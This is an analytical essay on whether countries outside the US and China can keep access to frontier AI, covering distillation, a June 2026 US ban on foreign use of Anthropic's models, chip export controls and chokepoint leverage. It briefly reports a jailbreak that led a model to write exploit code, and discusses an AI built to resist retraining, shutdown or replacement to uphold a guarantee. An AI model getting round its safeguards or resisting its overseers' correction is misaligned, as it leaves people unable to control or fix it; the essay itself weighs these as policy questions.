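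American companies can make distillation harder by watching for suspicious customers or limiting who can use their best models. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so Kimi K3 would have had few such answers to learn from.

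If Kimi K3's hacking results were weak because distillation was blocked, then blocking it works well, but the evidence is thin. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. A simpler explanation is that only three months before Kimi K3's release, American models made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

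A developer that kept its best model in-house would prevent distillation completely. Published estimates of how far open models lag would also be too low, because outsiders can't test the private model. If an open model is four months behind the best released model, and the developer has been using a better one privately for three months, the real lag is about seven months. In a takeoff with monthly doublings, those three extra months would increase the leader's advantage from a factor of 16 to a factor of 128.

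A developer that uses better models privately could widen its lead further by speeding up its own research. In April, Epoch thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that this change may already be under way. A follower with the same methods but fewer chips could run fewer AI systems as researchers, so the gap could grow even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

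### What could close it

Falling prices bring yesterday's best AI to many more users. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. AISI later compared the costs of newer models on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Later open model | Cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2, four months later | $6.12 | 60% |
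| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five months later | $0.28 | 98% |

These are advertised prices, and the comparison leaves out tasks that either model sometimes failed, so it may exaggerate the saving on difficult work. Epoch has also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Low prices can partly make up for lower quality. A user could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the cost of one long run of Opus 4.5 in a simulated network attack. The extra attempts help when it is easy to tell which one succeeded, as with a program that either works or crashes. They help much less with a business plan, because somebody would have to judge all 70 versions.

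The largest open models are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about 175 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. A French company can rent suitable machines nearby, but a university in Kenya may have to rent them from a foreign cloud company, which could cut off its access.

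Leaks would also help followers, but probably less in a takeoff, because people would do less of the research. Chips could matter more. If China made, smuggled or rented enough of them, its developers would depend less on distillation. Epoch thinks the American lead over China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run.

The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek kept publishing strong models in 2026, releasing at least eight between them from Kimi K2.5 in January to GLM-5.3 by August. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. So far there is little sign that the most capable open developers are withdrawing from open release.

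But most of the recent progress in open models comes from three companies, and any of them could stop releasing its models openly. Alibaba has moved towards closed models, and Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open ones, has wavered. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, but by July investors valued it at $65 billion, so they may eventually want it to charge for its best models.

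A government that has saved the weights of GLM-5.3 can keep using them even if the releases stop. But if AI capability doubled every four months, the frontier would advance by a further factor of 8 in a year. If it doubled every month, that factor would be about 4,000.

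## Would access to the best models be withdrawn?

The lag of open models matters much less to a country that can always buy access to the best closed ones. Before spring 2026, companies in most countries could usually buy access at about the same time as American companies. Then Anthropic decided that one of its models was too dangerous to sell widely, and two months later the US government barred foreigners from using two newer models.

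### Selected partners first

In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, reportedly none of them foreign, access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then offered places to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose many suppliers whose software other organisations depend on, because one repair there protects many people.

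TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries: Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and eight in western Europe. All are friendly to the United States, and all but India are rich. The list is incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa or Latin America. A bank in Nairobi would benefit when a partner repaired software the bank also used, but it could not check its own systems with Mythos.

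On 2 June, the day of the expansion, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Developers and officials then choose together which "trusted partners" get access next. Agencies must also help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence. The order makes no such provision for hospitals abroad, so they would get access later even if the scheme worked as planned.

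The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a new model, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to require one.

### The June directive

Access to Anthropic's most capable models changed repeatedly within three months:

| From | Who could use them |
|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met the security requirements |
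| 9 June | The general public (Fable 5) and Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers for either new model |
| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The general public (Fable 5) and selected American organisations (Mythos 5) |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking, and Mythos 5 has fewer.

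Late in the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both models. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered, for example, an engineer in Toronto, a British student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

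Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason only by word of mouth. They had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into pointing out several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

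In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the flaws minor and the jailbreak narrow. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if the government recalled every model with such a weakness. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear and transparent process set out in law. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added that every other model it had tested could write the same exploit, including the small and much weaker Haiku 4.5.

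Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had some outside support. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, as saying that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, however, blamed the company for not taking the problem seriously.

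Some observers suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Neither motive would reassure foreign customers, since they lost access either because of a security concern based on thin evidence or because of a dispute in Washington.

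### A ban on weak legal ground

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why a court might have struck down the directive. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Fable 5's users receive only answers to their questions, not the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that a rival with enough answers can copy a model through distillation, but that would not explain why Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a few hostile countries to justify a ban on all foreigners.

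A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). A foreign government that was relying on supporters in the State Department or the Pentagon to argue its case might therefore have found that they had not been consulted.

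### Protest abroad

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters on 14 June that the ban showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, according to Fortune (2026). The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the next day. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". President Emmanuel Macron argued that the ban would make allies' energy, water and health networks harder to defend, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026).

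Macron discussed with G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies whether "trusted partners" could use the best models while the general ban stayed in place, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The European Commission said that such measures must not discriminate. The Decoder reported that some European researchers wanted a huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

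Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to find every internal tool that sent requests to the two models and to block or redirect those requests. Firms whose software switched automatically to the newest model were most at risk of an interruption. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the ban took the strongest tools away from defenders while China was catching up.

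The allies' protests seem to have had little effect. Lutnick relaxed the ban in a letter on 26 June, crediting Anthropic's cooperation and its new safeguards (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He allowed only organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5, and kept the right to change the list "at any time". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 companies and agencies, all based in the United States. Their foreign employees could use the model, so an Italian working for an approved American bank had access even though the Bank of Italy did not.

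Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5. It had also promised officials earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and computing capacity for their tests. A new filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also rejected more harmless programming requests.

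### Controls since July

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to DW. Axios reports that the government reviewed the model and that OpenAI called the reviews unsustainable. The accounts differ on what the government did, but neither describes a licence requirement like the one Anthropic faced. Even so, a company may find such a request hard to refuse after seeing a competitor lose two products in one evening.

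Developers have also continued to hold back some abilities themselves. OpenAI announced in September that it was releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and business customers due to follow within days. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. According to Business Today, Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which was announced on 30 September. A staged release may only briefly delay a foreign company that wants a model for ordinary work, but a foreign cyber agency could wait much longer because developers hold back the abilities it most wants.

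Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American-linked buyers. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that the US government sees a higher risk of chips being diverted from these countries, and may add others. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one.

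Malaysia has attracted data centres by doing business with both powers, and the rule makes that strategy harder to sustain. The rule can hurt even close American partners such as Israel, where chip designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The same rule formally abolished what was left of the Biden administration's diffusion framework, including its control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to say that renting out computing power was a service it could not regulate, and now appears to claim authority over it. If courts accept that claim for chips, the department could more easily defend another ban on using a model remotely.

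### Why a country cannot store access

Countries can stockpile oil but not a closed AI model. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, which they could draw on during an embargo. Export controls on chips are also less abrupt than losing access to a model, since a country can go on using the chips it already has. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* calls control over the models themselves a newer and sharper instrument.

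A domestic data centre would not have avoided the licence requirement in June, which covered transfers inside foreign countries and access by any foreign national. If Anthropic had been running Fable 5 in Frankfurt, it would have needed a licence to let Germans use it there. The German government could have seized the data centre, but the model would soon have fallen behind without updates.

Hosting data centres may still help in a shortage, when a contract for local capacity could keep a customer from losing its place to a higher bidder. It helps much less against a legal ban, which overrides the contract.

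### What it costs in cyber defence

A model like Mythos can find likely flaws in a program's code and test whether an attacker could use them. Defenders who get access first can repair the flaws before criminals find them. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Defenders with access would therefore have a head start of roughly that length, while organisations that never get access would have none. An 18-day interruption would use up 5 to 10 percent of that head start.

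An older model is a poor substitute for the best one. If a tax office's software has 40 flaws that an attacker's model can find, and the office's own model finds and helps repair 30 of them, the attacker may need only one of the remaining ten. Given how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, by October criminals could download a model that hacks roughly as well as the best closed models did in spring.

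Countries without access still benefit when those with access fix shared software. When a Glasswing partner fixes a widely used operating system, a clinic in Ghana can install the update too. But companies with access are unlikely to check the software that Ghana's government wrote for itself. Attackers can also use updates to find the old flaws, as in Epoch's Firefox test, so organisations that take months to install an update may be in more danger after its release than before.

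Anthropic says defenders now have more trouble confirming and repairing all the software flaws than finding them. That work takes skilled people, and Britain and Japan have many of them, so they would lose a lot without access to Mythos. A government with three security engineers could not handle thousands of reported flaws, and might gain more from help installing updates quickly than from Mythos.

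### Reasons to restrict and reasons to sell

Fear of misuse motivated both Glasswing and the June directive. That fear grows as models become more dangerous, but a ban achieves little once a free Chinese model can do the same things. Developers also want to prevent distillation, but checking customers carefully would address much of that concern without excluding users such as a French hospital. The French AI and Digital Council (2026) points out that a country that loses access can also no longer use distillation to catch up.

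A shortage of compute does not appear to have caused any of the 2026 restrictions. In a takeoff it could become the strongest motive for restricting access, because chips that are serving foreign customers can't be used for AI research at the same time. Europe 2031 imagines rationing in 2029 for this reason. Access could also be a bargaining tool, as the suspension of Britain's technology deal suggested, though the United States is not known to have asked any foreign government for concessions in return for Fable 5.

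Developers lose money when they cannot sell abroad, and they need a great deal of it to train the next model. In June, when Anthropic was preparing to go public after investors had valued it at $965 billion, the ban gave new investors a reason to hesitate. The US government also wants American AI to spread, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models. If Washington kept withdrawing access, its partners in Pax Silica would also have less reason to contribute to the chip supply chain.

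Chinese competition also discourages withdrawal, since a customer who cannot buy from Anthropic may turn to Moonshot or Z.ai. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, found it absurd that officials would sell advanced chips to China while banning Britain from the best American models. But Chinese models may not always be available as a substitute. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, describes both Washington and Beijing as tightening control over frontier models.

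At present, the case for selling access seems stronger than the case for restricting it, except for hacking. A rapid takeoff would probably strengthen the case for restriction, because the models would be more dangerous, compute would be scarcer, and Chinese substitutes might be further behind. Developers would still want revenue, but a company close to superintelligence might expect to earn far more in the long run by using its chips for research than by serving customers. The United States would still need foreign machines and materials to make more chips, which is the main reason to expect that the countries supplying them would keep their access.

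### What eighteen days can show

The June episode shows that one member of the American cabinet can cut off every foreign user of a frontier model with one letter. He did so without warning or a review by other agencies, and he did not exempt even allies such as Britain and Japan. Market forces probably helped to end the ban, but they did not prevent it, so it is hard to argue that they will guarantee access.

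But the harm was small and the circumstances were unusual. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and they could return to Opus 4.8. If capability doubles every four months, the frontier advances by about 11 percent in 18 days. If it doubled every month, the frontier would advance by about 50 percent in 18 days and become 64 times as capable during a six-month ban. An 18-day interruption is therefore weak evidence of how a government would behave if it thought a long ban could decide which country dominated the world.

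Americans also lost access in June because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, so American customers and security experts had their own reasons to want the ban lifted. A developer that can check nationality could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners, and there would be less domestic pressure to end the ban. The approved list of 26 June already worked somewhat like this, restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations while foreign partners waited.

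Short interruptions and delayed access to the strongest cyber tools are likely enough that governments should plan for them now. A long ban on ordinary uses is less likely unless a takeoff raises the stakes. A middle power may prepare best by getting its cyber agency and main utilities onto an American list of trusted partners before the next emergency, because those partners were the first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June. Poorer countries have less chance of negotiating their own places, but several could ask for one place for a shared regional team to check the software their tax offices and hospitals use.

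## Would other countries' leverage last?

If the United States withdrew access to its AI during a takeoff, the countries best able to get it back would be those with something to withhold in return. But this leverage would last only for a limited time. Withholding would have to hurt the United States before the takeoff was over and before American companies found a substitute, and the country doing it would have to survive American retaliation in the meantime.

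*Challenges to Chokepoints*, by the Harvard scholar Dylan, applies a similar test to the Netherlands and ASML, based on interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials. It finds that even ASML, on its own, gave the Dutch little influence, which is discouraging for other countries.

### How long it would take to replace ASML

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines make light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, heating them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines guide it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Developing the technology cost tens of billions of dollars, and ASML builds about 70 of the machines a year.

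Winter-Levy and Leicht conclude that the United States could not quickly build its own chip supply chain. Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to have domestic chip supply chains in "a handful of years". The best evidence on how long this would take comes from China, which has had to do without EUV machines since Washington got the Dutch to block their export in 2019.

Chinese engineers, including former ASML employees, finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The prototype produces EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters revealed it that December. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt light source in October 2026. Chip factories need hundreds of watts. In both Mint's *Has China obtained the world’s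 most important machine?* and The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, outside experts are more doubtful than the people working on the project.

| Who expects it | What China would have | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government (official target) | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Li | Mass production of the start-up's light source | 2029–2031 |
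| Most experts, according to Mint | A working EUV machine | Possibly not until about 2036 |
| Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University | A machine for high-volume production | Probably after 2036 |

The United States would start much closer, because ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light sources in San Diego and ASML has a large research centre in Connecticut. American engineers would still need the German mirrors and lasers, and the experience of the Dutch staff who assemble the machines. But the United States might not need to copy the machines. Mint reports that some European officials fear Washington is trying to force ASML to move more of its business to America.

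AI could shorten the work, though by less than it speeds up design. Suppose replacing ASML would take ten years, with four spent on calculation and design and six on making parts, running tests and waiting for results. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the total falls to 6.4 years. If better simulations also halve the time spent on parts and tests, it falls to 3.4. Ahn thinks the tests are the hard part, because keeping particles and hydrogen under control inside the machine takes decades of accumulated know-how. But a latecomer at least knows the machine can work. In *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명*, the Korean journalist 최 quotes a former ASML engineer who thinks only the timetable is in doubt.

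A few years is therefore plausible for a country with very good AI. That would still be longer than a two-year takeoff, so the Dutch could have leverage throughout the takeoff and lose it soon afterwards.

### How soon a cut-off would hurt

If ASML stopped delivering machines, factories would keep making chips with the ones they had. Refusing to service those machines would do damage sooner. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories using older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines would produce a falling share of usable chips within 12 to 18 months. If EUV machines deteriorated at a similar rate, American developers might notice the effect only near the end of a two-year takeoff. Taiwanese and South Korean factories, which use many of the machines, would suffer before any company in California.

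Taiwan could act faster, because its chip manufacturer TSMC could stop shipments in a day. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow 2.2-fold in the first year, so if the supply of all new chips stopped at the start of that year, developers would end it with less than half the compute they expected. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China, so it would be risking its survival for better terms on AI.

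A halt in South Korean memory supplies would also hurt within months. The American company Micron makes similar memory but could not soon replace both Samsung and SK hynix. South Korea depends on American troops for its defence and on ASML's machines for its chip factories. The Korea Herald reports that Samsung recently ordered about 20 EUV machines for one new plant, more than a quarter of the number ASML makes in a year.

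Japan's chip-making chemicals are a different sort of asset, because factories use them up and have to keep buying more. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of some of them to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up its own producers, according to the Bennett School (2026). Stanford FSI warns that such leverage may lose its value after one use, or even one threat, because customers start looking for other suppliers.

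All of this leverage depends on developers wanting more chips during a takeoff, which they probably would.

### What happened when governments applied pressure

The Netherlands has never tried to withhold machines from the United States. Its dispute with Washington was over selling DUV machines to China, and it mostly lost. Under American pressure, it restricted exports of its most advanced DUV machines in June 2023. That October, the United States claimed authority over some less advanced Dutch machines, and in September 2024 the Dutch extended their own controls to match.

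ASML cannot easily escape American authority, because it uses American parts and software and makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Washington could have applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule from the start, and one former official described it to Dylan as a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances. Some officials also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

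This is only one dispute, and officials may remember their own decisions as bolder than they were. The Dutch might also accept more hardship to keep their hospitals' AI running than to protect ASML's sales in China. But the case suggests that whatever freedom to act the Dutch had came from American goodwill, which a less friendly president could withdraw.

The MATCH Act, which American senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, is a harder test of other countries' leverage. The bill would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on DUV machines, or the United States would enforce its own. It would also ban servicing the machines in China, which ASML's finance chief says could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or nearly €5 billion a year based on its 2025 revenue.

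The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, and France and the European Commission have backed it. Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* reports that President Macron called for solidarity with any member state under economic pressure, and that France's trade minister said all the EU's instruments remained available. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in quarrels between Western countries, but it attributes much of its account to Reuters and Bloomberg. The Dutch have had more support so far than in the Europe 2031 story. But the bill has not passed, so European governments have not yet had to accept losses for their solidarity. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* points out that if the Dutch give in, they may face retaliation from Beijing instead.

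China has used a chokepoint of its own much more effectively. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in electric motor magnets. It suspended them the following month under a trade truce in which Washington also suspended a rule that had widened American export controls. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says that China's hold on raw materials, magnets and batteries could disrupt the production of robots and self-driving vehicles in the United States and allied countries. China could make its threat because, unlike the Netherlands, it has a huge economy and does not rely on the United States for protection.

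The United States could retaliate in areas unrelated to chips. It reportedly suspended its technology deal with Britain because of a dispute over food standards. Winter-Levy and Leicht add that it has used Europe's reliance on its military protection to win trade concessions and to put pressure on Denmark over Greenland. A Dutch minister who wanted to stop ASML's deliveries would therefore also have to consider the risk to American support for Ukraine.

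### Customers, factories and electricity

A big market gives a country little influence over American developers when compute is scarce, but it may give more influence over China. Rhodium Group argues that China can earn money from AI beyond the models themselves only if its companies can sell abroad. Europe or India could therefore hurt Beijing by refusing to buy Chinese robots. Refusing would not get them access to American models, and China could retaliate by no longer selling them the magnets and batteries that their own factories need.

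Manufacturing skill could become more valuable once a takeoff spreads from software to industry. Winter-Levy and Leicht expect the shortage to shift towards the factories, robots and applied research that turn AI into products. The US has too little of these and China has plenty, so the US may need Japanese and South Korean robotics, German precision engineering and Indian drug research.

How long this leverage would last depends on how quickly American factories could expand. Suppose they make a quarter of the robots that American companies want, and demand grows by 50 percent a year. The United States would then need imports for nearly five years if the factories' output doubles every year, but for less than a year and a half if it quadruples.

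Countries can also lose such assets by selling them. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls the failure to keep the company a major strategic loss and recommends that governments be able to block similar purchases.

The United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and to get access to advanced models. But Chatham House notes that it still depends on Nvidia and OpenAI for the project. American companies would also need the site less once they had enough electricity at home.

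Hosting data centres can also make a country a target. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates during the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. A poorer country with cheap hydropower could offer sites, but it would struggle to defend them. Some poorer countries have critical minerals instead. New mines elsewhere take years to open, but if a government that depends on mineral exports cut them off, it would probably run out of money before its customers used up their supplies.

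### Armed forces and nuclear weapons

Ordinary armed forces offer less protection when they run on foreign technology. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones sent to attack Russian ships lost their connection near Crimea because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. Gupta worries about subtler interference with military AI. A supplier could slow a targeting system by a fraction of a second or switch a customer to an older model, and the customer might never be able to prove it. Middle powers also keep some control over technology they sell to each other. France has withheld the source code of the Rafale fighter from India, which needs French permission to fit its own weapons to the aircraft.

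Nuclear weapons might keep their value for longer. A country with a second-strike force can retaliate after a devastating attack, even if its economy is smaller than its enemy's. If France could still destroy twenty of the winner's cities, the winner would have little to gain from invading it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence, even for superintelligence, as a reason to doubt that anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Among outside countries, only Russia, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so the rest would have to rely on an ally's.

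A takeoff could weaken this protection by making submarines easier to find. A paper on international security by OpenAI considers what would happen if military science advanced by a century every decade. Before the last of twelve planned American submarines first went to sea, military science would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected by the time it retired. Britain and France each have four nuclear-armed submarines and usually keep only one or two at sea, so an enemy would not have to find many. It is not known whether any sensor could track them reliably, and physics may not allow it. Britain also draws its missiles from a stock shared with the United States, which makes them a poor defence against Washington.

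Deterring an invasion is also much easier than using nuclear weapons to demand AI or stop a rival's research. Amadori and colleagues describe any nuclear red line over AI as "hazy and terminal". It would be hazy because research advances in small steps, mostly in secret, with no clear event like tanks crossing a border, and terminal because there is no mild version of a nuclear strike. Few people would believe a French president who threatened to launch one over a training run, and a superpower that did believe the threat might attack first. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would probably encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions.

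A nuclear-armed country could keep its sovereignty and still become poor and dependent on foreign AI, because its missiles would not help its exporters or protect its hospitals from hackers.

### Why the winner might break its promises

Suppose Japan supplies materials to American chip-makers in return for equal access to American AI. During the takeoff, the materials are worth 30 to the United States and sharing the AI costs it 10, so it keeps the bargain. Later it can make the materials itself, so Japan's are worth only 2. Sharing still costs 10, so the United States would now gain by breaking its promise.

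Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The president who signs the agreement may intend to keep it, but Japan has no way to bind the next one. Normally a government that cheats one partner finds it harder to attract others. But Rendall and colleagues think a decisive advantage could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy, and the country at the top might not need partners.

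Japan could anticipate this and withhold its materials while they still mattered, which might leave both countries worse off than a reliable promise would. It could also demand things up front that would be hard to take back, such as chips installed in Japan, shares in factories and training for its engineers. These would lose value as technology advanced, but they would be worth more than a broken promise.

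William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. One reason is what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing who will benefit from them. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, and a deal would give the loser 40 of it. Each country expects 50 with or without the deal, so a cautious government would sign to avoid getting nothing. If one country's chance rises to 95 percent, it expects 95 without the deal and only 59 with it, so it refuses.

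Most outside countries have no chance of winning, so they have nothing to give up in such a deal. The United States and China could agree to share with each other and leave out Brazil. Someone would also have to enforce the agreement against the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a sturdier arrangement, in which data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain are spread across democratic countries. The winner would then need the others until it had rebuilt those parts at home.

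Davidson would go further and give allies kill switches, the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. This threat is more credible than a nuclear one because allies could destroy one site at a time. But the United States would have to accept the switches while it still needed its allies and leave them in place afterwards. With superintelligence, it might find a way to disarm them or build secret data centres. A hacker or a panicking ally could also use the switches to shut down machines that hospitals in many countries relied on.

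### An AI that refuses to conquer

The second stage of Davidson's plan applies if outside countries have failed to keep up. They would first demand a pause in AI development. They would also demand that superintelligence, once it existed, refuse to help any country attack them or interfere with their independence. The American economy could still outgrow theirs, but their citizens might be very rich by today's standards and would govern themselves.

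In the optimistic case, the United States gives up little, because it has little desire to conquer Britain or Japan. In return, other countries cooperate economically, leave American data centres alone and do not threaten nuclear war. In a stricter version, the AI would also guarantee them equal access to frontier models, which would deal with the economic gap.

Davidson himself takes the pessimistic case seriously. A binding refusal would have to survive a US government determined to get round it. The government could retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a newer model, change the law or bomb the data centres it ran on. To rule all of this out, Americans would have to permanently give the AI political and military power, which might seem insane to them. Doing so would also be extremely dangerous if the AI turned out to have other faults, because nobody could correct them.

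To verify the promise, other countries would have to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the AI. Davidson compares this to working out who would win a civil war. Inspecting how developers trained the AI would not be enough. He also expects governments to hand over control gradually, with no clear moment at which people could no longer take it back. An ally might therefore never know whether the guarantee had become binding.

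The AI would have to interpret its instructions, too. It could easily recognise an invasion of Portugal, but might be much less sure about a trade embargo that gave Portugal no choice but to obey. The US government would probably never agree to an AI that refused to help with pressure of any kind, but one that allowed all economic pressure might let the winner coerce other countries without an army.

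Davidson wants countries to push early for more modest steps that are possible now, because the countries' influence will shrink. They could ask to see the rules that govern powerful AI systems in the US government, and press for military AI that obeys international law. A president could later change those rules, but he would have to do so openly or deceive inspectors. Officials and allies would then be warned while they could still object.

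### Why acting together is difficult

A coalition of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have an unusual advantage. Chip production needs all four, so any one of them could do a lot of damage by holding out, even if the other three gave in. But that country would then face American pressure alone, so each government would prefer that another held out. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* offers one answer, a treaty whose members would impose every penalty together so that retaliation fell on all of them.

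Chatham House says that countries pool their power most successfully when they face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce discipline. The four chip-making places would struggle to meet these conditions. Taiwan fears China above all, the Netherlands' main dispute is now with Washington, and Japan and South Korea have fought a trade dispute over chip chemicals. Chatham House thinks that smaller groups of similar countries, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, may coordinate more easily than the EU. They could share data centres, but they have much less to withhold from a superpower than the chip-making places do.

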